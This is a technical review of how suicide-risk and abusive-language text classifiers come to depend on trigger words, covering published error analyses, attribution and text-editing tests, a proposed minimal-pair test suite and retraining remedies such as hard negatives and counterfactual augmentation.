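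Their neural model combined RoBERTa's vectors for successive messages into a prediction for the whole conversation. They had further pretrained RoBERTa on SafeUT messages, but hardware limits kept them from fine-tuning it on the risk labels. On average, the model found 62% of the higher-risk conversations, with a precision of 60%. A word-frequency model found only 40%, but with a precision of 76%.

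Four reviewers then read all the errors from one version of the neural model.

| What the reviewers found | False positives (33) | False negatives (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidality | 20 (60.6%) | 24 (75.0%) |
| Self-injury without intent to die | 9 (27.3%) | 10 (31.3%) |
| Abuse | 11 (33.3%) | 6 (18.8%) |
| Client stopped responding | 14 (42.4%) | 11 (34.4%) |
| Client's complaint fully resolved | 14 (42.4%) | 20 (62.5%) |

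Of the apparent false alarms, 20 (60.6%) contained signs of suicidality. The counsellors may still have been right about some of them, because a client can have suicidal thoughts and still be at low risk in a counsellor's judgement, and the "lower risk" label didn't exclude conversations in which suicide came up. These errors partly reflect where the researchers drew the line between the two labels. A service that wanted to find every conversation mentioning suicidal thoughts would count the 20 as correct alerts.

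The reviewers also judged each client's risk themselves. The paper reports their ratings of the 33 false positives inconsistently. According to its table, they rated 13 as higher risk, but according to its text, they rated only 40% as lower risk, which would make about 20 higher risk.

If the test set had about 88 higher-risk conversations, a tenth of the total, the model found 56 of them and its precision was roughly 63% (56/89). Counting 13 of the false positives as correct would raise precision to 78%, and counting 20 would raise it to 85%. Both of these higher figures are too favourable because the reviewers read only the errors. They rated 15 of the 32 false negatives as lower risk, against the counsellor's label, and might have done the same for some of the 56 conversations counted as correctly flagged.

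For the same reason, nobody knows whether 60.6% is unusual. Suicidality may be nearly as common in the lower-risk conversations that the model did not flag. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around 60.6% is wide, at about 44% to 75%.

Counsellors may make mistakes when handling several conversations at once, and they may know about a client's earlier contacts with the service, which aren't in the model's input. Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the model learned valid signs of risk despite errors in its training labels. The reviewers' findings are consistent with this, but also with a model that flags any discussion of suicide. Separating the two explanations would require reading low-risk conversations that mention suicide and checking which ones the model classified as low-risk.

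### Other words, images and speakers

The suspected cue may have nothing to do with suicide. *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model fine-tuned for six mental health tasks, one of which was to classify Reddit users as supportive, indicator, ideation, behavior or attempt. The model classified one long supportive thread as "behavior", although the thread contained sentences such as "Please don't kill yourself".

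Zhang and colleagues noticed that the thread also contained the placeholder "Hyperactive behavior" several times, and they think the word "behavior" pushed the model towards the label of the same name. They also blame the thread's length, leftover formatting code and the lack of clear boundaries between speakers. They don't report rerunning the model without the placeholder or with the speakers separated, so any of these could be the cause. Menta was also only 35% accurate on this task, and always choosing "ideation" would have scored about 34%, so a single error may not need a special explanation.

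Park and colleagues examined ten posts that GPT-4 had wrongly classified as harmful or illegal suicide content, about 7% of the 136 harmless or unrelated posts in the test set. In four of them, the image or the preceding conversation made the text more or less harmful than it seemed. Three others described harm to particular people but had nothing to do with suicide. A code list based only on uses of the word "suicide" would not cover these seven posts, so readers should be able to add codes as they go.

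Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions and a few examples but did not fine-tune it. Its errors therefore can't come from a shortcut learned by fine-tuning on their dataset, even where they resemble those of a fine-tuned classifier.

### Correct predictions without explicit words

Correct predictions can also contradict a simple keyword explanation. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* used 1,002 Facebook users' posts from the previous year to predict which users were at risk. The labels came from the users' answers to a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so no annotator had judged the posts.

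The best model had an AUC of 0.746, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen user at risk a higher score than a randomly chosen user who is not. Guessing would give 0.5. The model was moderately successful, apparently without much help from open disclosures. The researchers searched for explicit words among correctly flagged users and found almost none that referred to suicide; "I want to die", for example, was a complaint about cramps.

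The researchers then looked for words that distinguished these users from the others. These included "sad", "hurt", "cry", "pain" and "hospital", along with swear words. Words such as "happy", "wife" and "church" were typical of users whom the model had correctly classified as not at risk. A model can evidently identify some at-risk users even when their posts almost never mention suicide.

These word lists show what the users wrote, but not how the model used it. The researchers call their interpretation speculative. An idiom such as "my back is killing me" may have raised a user's score through the word "killing", through the mention of pain, or not at all. The search for explicit words covered only users the model had correctly flagged, so it can't show whether such words were less common in other groups. A model that relied on "pain" and "hospital" would also depend on particular words,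 though not the ones an analyst would think of first.

### Why an explanation needs a test

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the invented sentence "My brother's suicide was ten years ago, and I still can't sleep", and two readers code it as being about another person. That code is accurate, but it doesn't show that the word "suicide" triggered the flag. The trigger could also have been "can't sleep", the first-person wording, or a resemblance to bereavement posts labelled positive in the training data.

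Schoene and colleagues found that three fine-tuned models agreed with human emotion labels for suicide-related tweets less than would be expected by chance. As one possible reason, they suggest that the models give too much weight to a particular word, but this explanation fits the evidence poorly. For a tweet that began "i wanna die more than anything", two models predicted surprise and the third joy. A model that relied heavily on the word "die" would more likely have predicted sadness or fear. Another word may have dominated, or the models may work badly on tweets like these.

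Readers may disagree about the misclassified texts, as coders in the Twitter study by Metzler and colleagues often did about whether a tweet was serious. Even when readers agree, they may share the same mistaken idea of how the model works. Kappa measures how consistently they describe the texts, so a high value doesn't show that they have found the cause of an error.

Editing the text can test the competing explanations. If the word "suicide" caused the false alarm about the brother, replacing it with "death" should lower the score sharply, while deleting "and I still can't sleep" should make little difference. If the sleeplessness was the cause, the results should be reversed. If either is enough to trigger the label, the text will stay flagged until the analyst makes both changes. Before running the model on the altered sentences, the analyst should write down which result would count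 against the preferred explanation.

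## Testing whether the word itself drives the prediction

Developers can measure how much a trigger word contributed to a prediction by scoring its importance, removing it, replacing it, or keeping it and changing its context. The table lists these tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | Which words are worth testing | Whether changing a word would change the label |
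| Deleting or masking the word | Whether the score depends on the word being there | Whether the model reacted to the missing word or to a changed or broken sentence |
| Neutral paraphrase | Whether this particular word matters when the meaning stays the same | Whether the model responds to a change of context |
| Minimal pairs | Whether the model responds to context that changes the correct label | Which word caused a wrong label |

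### Attribution scores

An attribution method scores each token's contribution to the classifier's output. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are widely used and calculate these scores in different ways.

LIME makes hundreds or thousands of copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are visible. A word's weight in the linear model is its score.

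SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. Calculating a word's exact value would mean adding the words of a text one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the classifier's output when that word is added. Even a short text has too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the average.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline that carries no information, such as vectors of zeros, and moves in small steps towards the vectors of the actual text. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each token:

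attribution of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average gradient along the way

Here xᵢ is the token's vector and bᵢ is its baseline. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the vectors on either side of it and adding the results.

Take the invented sentence about the brother's suicide and the writer who still can't sleep. Suppose the classifier gives it a probability of 0.92. If either "suicide" or "can't sleep" is missing, the probability is 0.90, and if both are missing, it is 0.10. Treating "can't sleep" as one unit, the Shapley value of "suicide" is

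½ × [(0.90 − 0.10) + (0.92 − 0.90)] = 0.41

SHAP assigns 0.41 to both "suicide" and "can't sleep", yet removing "suicide" alone lowers the probability by only 0.02. Either cue is enough to trigger the label, so SHAP divides the credit between them. An analyst who sees 0.41 for "suicide" may wrongly expect the alert to disappear without the word.

Methods can also score the same word in a text differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which one method gave the name "Eastwood" the highest score, LIME and another method gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score.

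To find out which attribution methods to trust, they added training examples containing an artificial word that fully determined the label, then fine-tuned BERT. The model gave almost every new text containing such a word the matching label, while a model without this training performed at chance on the same texts. A reliable attribution method should therefore rank the artificial word first, and the table shows how often each method did.

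| Method | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The simplest method, the size of the gradient at each token, did best, but it is always positive, so it can't show whether a word raises or lowers the score. LIME was less reliable when a word determined the label only if a second word was present. In those cases, between 59% and 88% of its top two words were correct with 3,000 copies. In suicide classifiers, the effect of "suicide" may likewise depend on a nearby "I" or "not".

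Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. Their planted words were also new to BERT and predicted the label perfectly, whereas "suicide" already has a meaning and is relevant to the task. It may therefore be harder to detect, and a high attribution score for it would not by itself show that the classifier is faulty.

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, SHAP scores for a German helpline model linked suicidal ideation to self-reference, negation, low self-esteem and isolation. This suggests that the model uses more than a few explicit terms. But "I don't want to live" and "I don't want to die" both contain a negation, and a high score for "don't" does not show that the model distinguishes them. The paper also warns that a token has no fixed effect in a transformer, so it is hard to generalise from such scores.

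### Deleting or masking the word

A more direct test is to delete the word and run the classifier again. If the probability hardly changes, the word was not necessary for the prediction in that text. Developers can automate this for thousands of texts, but the results are easy to misread.

Deleting the keyword may change the correct label. "I think about suicide most nights now" becomes "I think about most nights now", which no longer expresses suicidal ideation. A good classifier should give the second version a lower score, so the drop isn't evidence of a shortcut. "I'm not considering suicide" becomes "I'm not considering", and the reader no longer knows what the author denies.

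Deleting a word may leave text unlike anything in the training data, in which case the prediction may change because the sentence is broken. LIME has the same problem because it hides words too. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME was less precise on average when it erased words than when it replaced them with a placeholder. BERT has one placeholder for hidden words and another for unknown words, and the one for unknown words often worked better. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning never uses the placeholder for hidden words.

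Masking can also mislead because BERT learned to guess hidden words in pretraining. In "She volunteers for a [hidden word] prevention lifeline", the context makes the word easy to guess, and the network may respond much as if it were still there. A small change in the prediction after masking therefore doesn't prove that the word is unimportant.

Deletion is most useful as a screen. Developers can delete the keyword from every false alarm, sort the texts by how far the score fell, and test those with the largest drops using better edits. They should also delete other words of similar length. If deleting "yesterday" changes the score just as much, the classifier is sensitive to damaged text in general.

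### Replacing the word with a neutral paraphrase

Replacing the word can keep the sentence natural and its correct label the same. The right substitute depends on the text, such as "death" in a bereavement post or "madness" in a joke. A second person should check that the label is still correct for each edited text, without seeing the classifier's score.

For n pairs of texts, the mean paired change in probability is

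mean Δp = (1/n) × Σ [p(edited text) − p(original text)]

A negative value means that removing the word lowers the probability of the positive label. The five pairs below are invented, and every text in them belongs to the negative class.

| Original | Edited | p before | p after | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suicide is the subject of tonight's documentary." | "Grief is the subject of tonight's documentary." | 0.88 | 0.41 | −0.47 |
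| "My cousin's suicide still makes no sense to me." | "My cousin's death still makes no sense to me." | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.31 |
| "Wearing sandals on this hike was suicide." | "Wearing sandals on this hike was madness." | 0.71 | 0.06 | −0.65 |
| "I'm not thinking about suicide, only about sleep." | "I'm not thinking about ending my life, only about sleep." | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| "Our teacher gave a lesson on suicide prevention." | "Our teacher gave a lesson on crisis prevention." | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.52 |

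The changes add up to −2.01, so the mean of the five is −0.40. A paired t-test shows whether a mean this far from zero could easily arise by chance. The standard deviation of the changes is 0.23, which gives a standard error of 0.23/√5, or about 0.10, and t is about −4.0. With only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.68 to −0.12, but it excludes zero.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all five originals and two of the edited texts. The denial's score hardly changes, perhaps because "ending my life" is another trigger phrase or because the model handles negation badly. In the first pair, the edit changes the topic from suicide to grief, so the drop in score may reflect the topic as well as the word. A paraphrase such as "people who take their own lives" would keep the topic but introduce another phrase that may act as a trigger, so using both edits helps to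 separate the two effects.

When a probability is near 0 or 1, a large effect may change it only slightly. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 lowers the logit by 3.0, about as much as a fall from 0.82 to 0.18. Developers should therefore examine changes in the logit too.

Replacing any word can change a classifier's score a little, so the test needs a control. In a film-review experiment, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced an actor's name that was linked to negative reviews with a random name of the same length and gender. Accuracy on positive reviews was 63.5% with the linked name and 83.1% with the random one.

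Eshuijs and colleagues then ran the network on a review with the random name, but copied in internal values from a run with the linked name. These values came from the first layer and a few components near the output. Copying them lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, more than half of the original 19.5-point drop, so these parts of the network accounted for much of the shortcut. The method requires full access to the model, and they applied it to GPT-2, not to a suicide classifier.

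### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair keeps the trigger word and changes the context just enough to change the correct label. For example, "I want to talk about my suicidal thoughts" is a disclosure, while "I want to talk about his suicidal thoughts" is about someone else. A classifier that relies only on the keyword gives both sentences the same label.

A pair like this tests the shortcut most directly, because the word stays the same and only the context changes. But if a classifier flags both sentences, the cause could be "thoughts" or "I want to talk". Adding a paraphrase to the pair helps identify which phrase is responsible. The probabilities here are invented.

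| Whose thoughts | "suicidal thoughts" | "wish to die" |
|---|---|---|
| "my" (positive) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| "his" (negative) | 0.91 | 0.20 |

Removing "suicidal" lowers the predicted probability by 0.71 in the harmless sentence but by only 0.04 in the disclosure, so a developer who tested only disclosures would miss how much the word matters. Switching between "my" and "his" changes the prediction when the text says "wish to die" but barely changes it when the text says "suicidal". Developers who want to explain false alarms should therefore edit negative texts.

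It is best to count a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both texts correctly. A keyword rule and random guessing both get half the texts right, but the keyword rule gets none of the pairs right and random guessing gets a quarter of them.

### False sufficiency in abusive-language classifiers

Nejadgholi and colleagues applied this idea to three public classifiers based on RoBERTa, which they named Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval after their training data. They tested the concept of describing a protected group, such as women or Muslims, with words like "disgusting". Such descriptions are often abusive, but a sentence telling someone to stop using them is not.

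Their challenge set had 140 hateful and 140 non-hateful sentences from HateCheck, a published test set for hate-speech classifiers. All of them contained the concept. They calculated accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and took the area under the resulting curve:

false sufficiency = 1 − area under the accuracy curve

With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, this works out as

false sufficiency = ½ − ½ × (mean p for positives − mean p for negatives)

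A perfect classifier, which gives every positive text a probability of 1 and every negative text 0, scores 0, and one that gives both groups the same average probability scores 0.5. Jigsaw scored 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50. Jigsaw therefore gave hateful sentences an average probability only 0.20 higher than sentences objecting to hate, while TweetEval gave both about the same average. All three classifiers flagged most of both groups over a wide range of thresholds.

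The score alone does not show how many negatives the classifier flags, because a classifier that flags nothing can also score 0.5. Developers should therefore report that number alongside the score. The score also penalises a classifier that gives every positive text 0.55 and every negative text 0.45, although a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly.

Nejadgholi and colleagues built a second challenge set that described groups such as teachers and football players with words for particular emotions. For each emotion, they wrote five abusive and five non-abusive templates and inserted eight groups into each. False sufficiency for disgust was 0.08 for Jigsaw, 0.13 for Civil Comments and 0.36 for TweetEval. The figures for anger were much closer, at 0.28, 0.35 and 0.36. The same model can evidently classify text correctly in context with one kind of trigger and fail with another, so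 a suicide classifier that does well with "suicide" needs a separate test for "self-harm".

Writing a challenge set takes work, so they also tried a measure that needs no labelled pairs. It builds on TCAV, a method for testing whether a concept affects a network's output.

1. They generated short sentences that express the concept and collected random tweets for comparison.
2. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using RoBERTa's vectors. The direction that points from the random tweets towards the concept sentences represents the concept.
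3. They took 2,000 other tweets and calculated how the logit would change if each tweet's vector moved slightly in that direction.
4. They recorded how often the logit rose and by how much, then compared both figures with those for random concepts.

For the concept about protected groups, the logit rose for every tweet in Jigsaw and TweetEval and for 67% of tweets in Civil Comments. The average rise was 0.15 in TweetEval, 0.05 in Civil Comments and 0.04 in Jigsaw, where it was no larger than for random concepts. TweetEval was therefore the worst by this measure, as it was on the challenge set.

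The agreement is weaker in the results for separate emotions. Civil Comments and TweetEval had almost the same false sufficiency for anger, but the average rise was 0.02 in one and 0.17 in the other. Jigsaw had a larger rise than Civil Comments for all four emotions, yet did better on every challenge set. Three classifiers provide little evidence that the measure can rank models that are close to each other. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing models, not as an absolute score.

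The measure at least concerns the output, unlike Ghanadian and colleagues' analysis of the topics that suicide classifiers represent internally. A model may represent a topic clearly without using it to choose a label.

### From a correlation to a tested dependence

All these tests require someone to suspect a word first. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, also automates the search. It takes training texts and produces a list of patterns that affect a particular model. They applied it to the inference dataset MNLI.

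1. **Finding candidates.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read 5,000 training examples in small batches without seeing their labels. It proposed patterns and wrote each as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the system had removed duplicates and faulty code.
2. **Replicating the correlation.** The system calculated how strongly each pattern was associated with a label in 70% of the examples. It kept significant associations with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, then required them to pass again on the other 30%. The ten best patterns went forward.
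3. **Screening on counterexamples.** The system selected examples that contained a pattern but had a different correct label from the one it suggested. It checked whether the model predicted the suggested label more often for these than for examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
4. **Editing and checking.** GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code from the first step confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked the label. Rejected edits went back for another attempt.
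5. **Measuring the change.** A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 0.03 on average, with p < 0.01 in a paired t-test.

This last step produced the totals mentioned earlier, nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table gives the figures for four of the ten. The p-values come from one training run of each model.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean Δp, BERT | p-value, BERT | p-value, RoBERTa |
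|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 3.5 | 106 | −0.150 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.9 | 421 | −0.079 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| "Is" or "there" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.4 | 78 | −0.068 | 0.003 | 0.91 |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | 10.0 | 27 | −0.074 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The third row shows most clearly that a model doesn't always use a correlation in its training data. BERT used the pattern and RoBERTa did not, although both trained on the same examples and the pattern's odds ratio was higher than word overlap's. RoBERTa's error rate had also been high enough to pass the screening step for this pattern, so a high error rate in a keyword slice can't replace a test with edited texts.

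The negative result in the last row is less secure. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by about as much as in the row above, but the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may still use the pattern.

The finding that BERT relied on none of the tested word patterns in film reviews and similar texts also has limits. The patterns' odds ratios averaged about 5, yet the mean changes after the edits were only −0.003 and −0.007 on the two datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that words such as "excellent" express what the label measures. But the edits also preserved the label, so a favourable review stayed favourable and still contained other signs of it. The result shows that BERT did not need those words in those reviews, but it might still rely on "excellent" in an unfavourable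 one.

The inference experiments edited only examples whose correct label matched the pattern, and the same limitation would matter for suicide-related text. The equivalent test would remove "suicide" only from real disclosures, which can miss a strong shortcut, as the invented "my" and "his" sentences show. A test for this domain should also edit jokes, news reports and denials.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the automatic edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. When a text contained several patterns, however, UNMASK usually removed them together, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any one. UNMASK also can't find a shortcut that is hard to express as a simple rule, such as a forum's general style. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test it on suicide data, so nobody knows how many of its candidate shortcuts would be confirmed there. Language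 models may also preserve the label less reliably when they rewrite an ambiguous disclosure. A full run for language inference cost about $10 in model fees, so checking the edits by hand would probably be the main expense.

### A test suite for suicide-related classifiers

A developer who repeats these tests after every change to a model needs a fixed set of texts. Published test sets for suicide classifiers are hard to find, but *DECK* (Novikova and Shkaruta, 2022) presents a similar set of 23 tests for depression classifiers. It tests BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller variant called ALBERT. Most of the tests add a sentence about a symptom to an existing text and check how the model's confidence changes.

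One of the two tests for suicidal ideation adds "I want to kill myself" or "I wish I were dead" to a text, and the model fails if its confidence drops by more than 0.1. The other adds a reassuring sentence, such as "I never think about killing myself", and the model fails if its confidence rises by more than 0.1. RoBERTa passed the second test for 61% to 67% of texts, depending on the dataset. All three models did worse on the suicide tests than on those for other symptoms. Scores on this type of test had almost no correlation with standard measures such as accuracy.

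DECK's pass criterion is lenient, because a model that ignores the added sentence passes both tests. Novikova and Shkaruta also kept only the symptom sentences that most of their models classified as depressed, which may have removed some of the most informative failures. The RoBERTa model with the 67% pass rate had an AUC of 0.51 on its own test data, which is close to chance, so it had learned little for the tests to examine.

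Minimal pairs allow a stricter test. The suite below uses invented examples, and its sizes and limits are suggestions.

| Category | Positive text | Negative text | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I've been having suicidal thoughts." | "I haven't been having suicidal thoughts." | 100 |
| Past state | "I feel suicidal these days." | "I felt suicidal in those days." | 100 |
| Another person | "I'm scared by my suicidal thoughts." | "I'm scared by her suicidal thoughts." | 100 |
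| Quotation or news | "I feel suicidal tonight." | "'I feel suicidal tonight' is the song's first line." | 100 |
| Figurative use | "Losing her has made me suicidal." | "Losing at chess has made me suicidal, haha." | 100 |
| Prevention | "I rang the suicide helpline to get help for myself." | "I rang the suicide helpline to volunteer." | 100 |
| General discussion | "I keep thinking about suicide as a way out." | "I keep thinking about suicide as an essay topic." | 100 |
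| No trigger word | "I don't want to wake up tomorrow." | "I don't want to wake up early tomorrow." | 100 |

A classifier passes a category if it labels both texts correctly in at least 90 of the 100 pairs. At exactly 90, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 83% to 94%. The classifier must pass every category, whatever its average, because a model that handles jokes well may still flag every denial. The developer should also report missed disclosures and false alarms separately, since a service may tolerate one much better than the other.

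The suite should also have 200 paraphrase pairs, half of them disclosures and half hard negatives, in which only the trigger word changes and the correct label stays the same. A classifier passes on each half if the 95% interval for the mean change in probability lies between −0.10 and 0.10 and no more than five predicted labels change. Requiring the whole interval to fall within that range prevents a classifier from passing merely because there are too few pairs to detect an effect. If the changes vary as much as in the five invented examples, the interval from 100 pairs will extend about 0.05 on either side of the mean.

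These calculations assume that the pairs are largely independent. Inserting 20 names into five templates produces 100 texts but tests only five wordings, so most pairs need their own sentence. The suite should include other trigger words, such as "self-harm", and some pairs should sit inside longer messages like those the classifier will receive. Figurative examples should cover the three types that *FigSIM* labels in suicide-related memes: metaphor, puns or double meanings, and irony. At least two people should label every text without seeing the other text in its pair. They should rewrite any text they disagree on, because every text in a functional test must have a clear label, and keep ambiguous cases for the ordinary test set.

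The developer must keep the suite out of the training data and write new pairs from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the model that scores best on the same sentences will eventually favour one that happens to suit them. A model that passes every category may still have faults that the suite doesn't cover.

A test suite for another language needs sentences written in that language rather than translated from English. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) warns against building detection tools from translated lists of English words, because much of the language people use about suicide and death is metaphorical and local. A joke may no longer be a joke once translated, and an idiom that local readers would recognise as a disclosure may have no English counterpart.

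## Retraining with harder examples, masked words or reweighted groups

A developer whose classifier fails these tests can add harder training examples, hide some words during training, or give some examples more weight. Each method makes the trigger word less useful for predicting the training labels. If the retrained classifier ignores the word "suicide" altogether, however, it will miss some open disclosures.

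### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are the most direct remedy for false alarms. In the invented dataset of 2,000 posts, replacing 290 ordinary negatives with hard ones leaves 600 positives and 300 negatives that contain "suicide". A model that has learned only the word can then give these posts a probability of no more than 600/900, or 0.67, and the gradients change:

| Posts with "suicide" | Per post, before | Total, before | Per post, after | Total, after |
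|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.016 | −9.8 | −0.333 | −200 |
| Negative | +0.984 | +9.8 | +0.667 | +200 |

The totals still cancel, so the word's weight doesn't change. But the gradient from each positive post is now about 20 times larger, so the model can learn what else distinguishes a disclosure. If half of the 600 positives contain a first-person wish to die, the combined size of their gradients is 100 instead of 5.

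Developers can use their error analysis to decide which hard negatives to collect. The invented classifier that flagged 50% of denials and 12% of figurative uses needs more examples of denials rather than figurative uses. Developers can find hard negatives efficiently by running the current classifier on unlabelled posts that contain the keyword and having people label the posts with the highest scores. Some will be real disclosures, which belong in the training set as positives because discarding them would make the keyword look less informative than it is.

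The best evidence that retraining with harder examples works comes from language inference, where McCoy and colleagues largely stopped BERT from relying on the word-overlap rule by adding examples in which the rule fails. Results on suicide-related text are less encouraging. The Robin corpus and the Twitter data of Metzler and colleagues both contained hard negatives, yet BERT still flagged many of Robin's bereavement posts and failed to recognise about a third of the off-topic tweets. Neither study compared the same model trained with and without hard negatives, so how much they helped is unknown.

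The main drawback of hard negatives is the time it takes to label them. Training on them also lowers the scores of all texts that contain the keyword, including disclosures, so the developer has to choose the threshold again on a sample with a realistic mix of posts.

### Disclosures without the trigger word

Hard negatives do little to help a classifier detect suicidal people who never use the keyword. That requires more positive training examples such as "I don't want to wake up tomorrow". These posts are hard to find because keyword searches miss them, so some researchers generate them.

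*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) describes one procedure for generating posts that express suicidal ideation indirectly. The researchers picked a pattern of negative thinking at random, replaced explicit thoughts of death with an indirect image, such as "staring at a blank screen", and added a realistic situation, such as a factory closure. A language model then wrote the post. Two annotators read each text independently, and the researchers kept only those in which both saw suicidal ideation. This produced about 1,308 texts.

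They built the set to test language models, not to train classifiers, and every text in it is positive. Adding it to a training set of human-written posts would create a new shortcut, because every text in the language model's style would have a positive label. A developer who wants to train on such texts should generate negatives in the same way, for example posts by people worried about the same factory closure but without thoughts of suicide.

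### Rewriting a text to change its label

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of existing texts to the training set, each changed just enough to reverse the correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced the method in 2020 and had people make the edits by hand.

Suppose editors rewrite each of the 610 posts that contain "suicide" in the original invented dataset, reversing the label but keeping the word, and add the rewrites to the dataset. The 600 disclosures yield 600 new negatives, and the ten negatives yield ten new positives. The word then appears in 610 positives and 610 negatives, and its odds ratio falls from 148.5 to about 2.5. Because the two texts in each pair also share most of their other words, the network has to learn from the few that differ.

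Editing disclosures to make negative examples can create a new shortcut, because the quickest edit is to insert "not". If most editors do this, "not" becomes associated with the negative label, and the classifier may wrongly label "I do not want to live" as negative. Editors should therefore vary what they change, including the speaker, the time and whether the author is quoting someone, and should also write disclosures that contain a negation.

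More recent studies use language models instead of human editors. Ravuru and Srivastava describe several examples from language inference. Wu and colleagues (2022) generated new training data, using a z-statistic to identify suspicious features. Jaimes (2025) looked for suspicious word pairs and had a language model edit the first sentence so that the label changed. These methods make rewriting less work, but people still need to check the edits because an ambiguous disclosure is harder to relabel than a simple sentence pair from language inference.

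### Synthetic posts on neglected topics

A classifier may also depend on familiar topics because the training data contains few others. In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) compared the topics in Reddit data with 23 risk factors from the psychological literature. One of their sources was a University of Maryland dataset that labels Reddit users by suicide risk. Using a topic model on 490 posts from its suicidal classes, they found 115 about depression and 52 about anxiety, but none about racism, immigration, perfectionism or the death of a loved one.

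To fill the gaps, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, write suicidal and non-suicidal posts about the risk factors. Two annotators checked the labels and changed 10% of them. The synthetic set had 908 posts and the augmented set had 1,055, a difference of 147, which is exactly 30% of the 490 real posts.

This share came from the group's earlier experiments. In 2024 they had added real data to synthetic posts in steps of 10%, and at 30% the classifier matched or beat one trained on all the real data. In the 2025 study they fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, on each set:

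| Training data | Accuracy, real test | F1, real test | Accuracy, synthetic test | F1, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Augmented | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The gain on real posts is smaller than the rise in F1 from 0.87 to 0.91 suggests. In the group's 2024 version of the real test set, 110 of 172 users were labelled suicidal. If the later study used the same users, the rise in accuracy from 0.87 to 0.88 amounts to about two people. With that mix, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 would have an F1 of at least 0.88 for the suicidal label. The reported F1 of 0.87 was therefore probably calculated differently from the 0.91, which makes accuracy the safer comparison.

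With the same mix, labelling every user suicidal would give an accuracy of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78, not far below the 0.72 and 0.81 of the model trained only on synthetic posts. The real posts were therefore essential, even though they made up only 14% of the augmented set.

The large gain on synthetic posts is harder to interpret. The classifier may have learned to recognise ideation in posts on new topics, or it may have adapted to the way language models write. Still, matching the performance of the full real dataset with less than a third of its posts is useful where real posts are scarce or sensitive.

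None of these scores measures dependence on keywords. In their 2026 study of internal representations, Ghanadian and colleagues came closer by examining how ALBERT represents each topic before and after augmentation. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each internal vector using a few of 4,096 learned features. For each topic, they averaged the features over synthetic posts about it and compared the result with the average for unrelated Reddit posts:

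cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two average vectors. A distance of 0 means they point in the same direction, and a larger distance means the network separates the topic more clearly from ordinary posts.

The distance rose for 11 of the 13 topics in their table. It went from 0.18 to 0.51 for relationship problems and from 0.02 to 0.20 for immigration. It fell slightly for hopelessness, from 0.22 to 0.20, and for unemployment, from 0.90 to 0.82.

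Clearer separation does not prove that a classifier relies less on keywords. A network that relied only on the word "immigrant" would also separate posts about immigration from others. Style may also contribute to the separation, because the topic posts were synthetic, the comparison posts were real, and only the augmented model had trained on synthetic text. Ghanadian and colleagues note that the distances do not establish what causes a prediction.

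A more direct test would use minimal pairs on the new topics, such as "My visa was refused and I don't want to live" and "My visa was refused and I don't want to leave". If augmentation has taught the classifier to use context, it should label more of these pairs correctly than the version trained on real posts alone.

### How augmentation can inflate a test score

Augmentation can raise a test score without improving the classifier. If a developer makes five copies of a post, changes a few words in each and then splits the data at random, some copies will probably land in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then classify the test copies correctly by memorizing the training copies.

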